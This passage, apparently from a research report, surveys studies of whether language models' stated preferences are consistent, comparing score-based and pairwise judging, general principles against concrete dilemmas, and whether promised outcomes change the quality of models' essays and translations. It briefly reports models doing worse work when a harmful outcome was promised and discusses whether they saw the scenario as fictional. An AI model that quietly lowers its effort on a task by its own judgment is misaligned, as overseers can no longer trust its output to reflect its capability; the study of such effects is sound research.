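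Similar conflicts appear when models grade text. According to *TrustJudge* (2025), a model can score one answer lower than another and still choose it in a direct comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average gap between two answers' scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models still picked a winner when they had to choose, but they often picked a different one when asked again.

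### General principles and particular cases

People often endorse a principle and then act against it, and several researchers have looked for the same inconsistency in models. These researchers call a model's answers about general principles its stated preferences and its answers about particular cases its revealed preferences. Since the cases are hypothetical, both kinds of answer are stated preferences in the sense used in this report.

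In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete versions. They estimated how often a model endorsed a principle across ten paraphrases of the general question, and how often its choices in the concrete cases followed that principle. The average absolute difference between the two rates was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For example, a model that endorsed a principle 90% of the time and followed it 53% of the time would have a difference of 0.37.

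Some of these differences look like real inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and that a self-driving car should swerve into one person to avoid hitting five. When swerving would hit two people, it said the car should not swerve, although this would still save three lives on balance. (A person who accepts one death to save five hasn't strictly agreed to accept two, so even this case allows a defence.)

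Other questions test the principle poorly. One asks whether employees should be paid according to their contribution, but its concrete versions ask why someone who contributes 5% less than others wants equal bonuses. GPT-4.1 attributed this to self-interest when the person was a colleague, and to a more respectable reason when the person was "you". This double standard concerns motives, so it doesn't show that the model's position on pay changed. Another general question asks whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, which is a factual question about other people. The average differences therefore probably overstate how often the models departed from their stated principles.

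Gu and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions, though it did choose in concrete cases. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of neutral answers in 24 models. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, twice for each model, first by asking it to compare the values in pairs and then from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They measured how well the general ranking from the pairs agreed with the ranking from the dilemmas, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the opposite order.

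| Neutral answers allowed | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|
| In neither set of questions | Varied widely between models |
| In the general questions only | Rose markedly, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both sets | Near zero or negative for many models |

When a model is allowed to answer "equal preference" or "depends", its weakest comparisons drop out of the general ranking. Mahajan and colleagues think the remaining comparisons better reflect its firm priorities. In the dilemmas, many models chose the neutral option so often that too few choices remained for a stable ranking. Low agreement in the last row is therefore not evidence that the models contradicted themselves.

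The same difficulty affects the higher figure. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral on 90% of them, its ranking of all 16 is based on 12 comparisons. Neutral rates for the general questions ranged from 48% to 100%. A model could answer neutrally because it has no preference between two values or because it has learned to avoid controversy, and the rankings don't show which.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own general ranking in its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This reminder often reduced agreement between the ranking and the model's choices, and it did so consistently for the Claude models. If the models had simply failed to apply their principles, the reminder should have increased agreement.

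### Working for a preferred outcome

Prices and principles are still only answers to questions, but Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferences affect how well a model does a task. They fitted utilities for seven models over political policies and over lives saved, broken down by religion, country and animal species. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

The rankings were also almost perfectly monotone. Within a given religion, country or species, the correlation between the order of the numbers saved and the order of the utilities averaged 0.9998. Qwen3.6 Plus put cockroaches in its three lowest places among the animals and still ranked saving 60 above saving two, and two above one. (A habit of choosing larger numbers would produce the same order.)

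Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in whether that outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other models judged the two entries in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes.

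With 75 pairs for each combination of seven models, four tasks and four topics, there were 8,400 comparisons, of which more than half ended in a tie. The other tests used the same kind of task and judging:

| Entry written with | Compared with | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome | A less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to try hard | No such appeal | 76.8% |
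| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect was probably small compared with the effect of telling the model to try hard. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A bigger gap in utility didn't reliably help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote the essays. Telling the models to try hard did improve their work, so they were not already doing their best.

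One objection is that the models may have recognised the competition as fictional. A model that doesn't believe a sponsor will save 1,000 people has no reason to write a better essay for their sake, however much it would prefer them to live. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes presented in the same kind of prompt did change the models' work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed such a suspicion and much more often treated the scenario as real.

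The reply about harmful outcomes is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose outcomes that training had probably taught the models not to assist, and a model may still refuse to assist them in a story it doesn't believe. The models' written reasoning is better evidence, although it may not include everything that affects their work. Smaller, more believable stakes would make a better test.

Unlike the harmful outcomes, the less preferred outcome in three of the four topics still saved someone's life, so both versions of the prompt gave the model a good reason to write well. A person who would rather save 60 people than one might not write a noticeably better essay for the larger number. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the preferred outcomes also led to no better writing than the ordinary prompt, whereas the appeal to try hard did.

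Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate a model, though they allow that such motives could appear in other settings or in newer models. They also cite work by Slama and colleagues from the same year, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.
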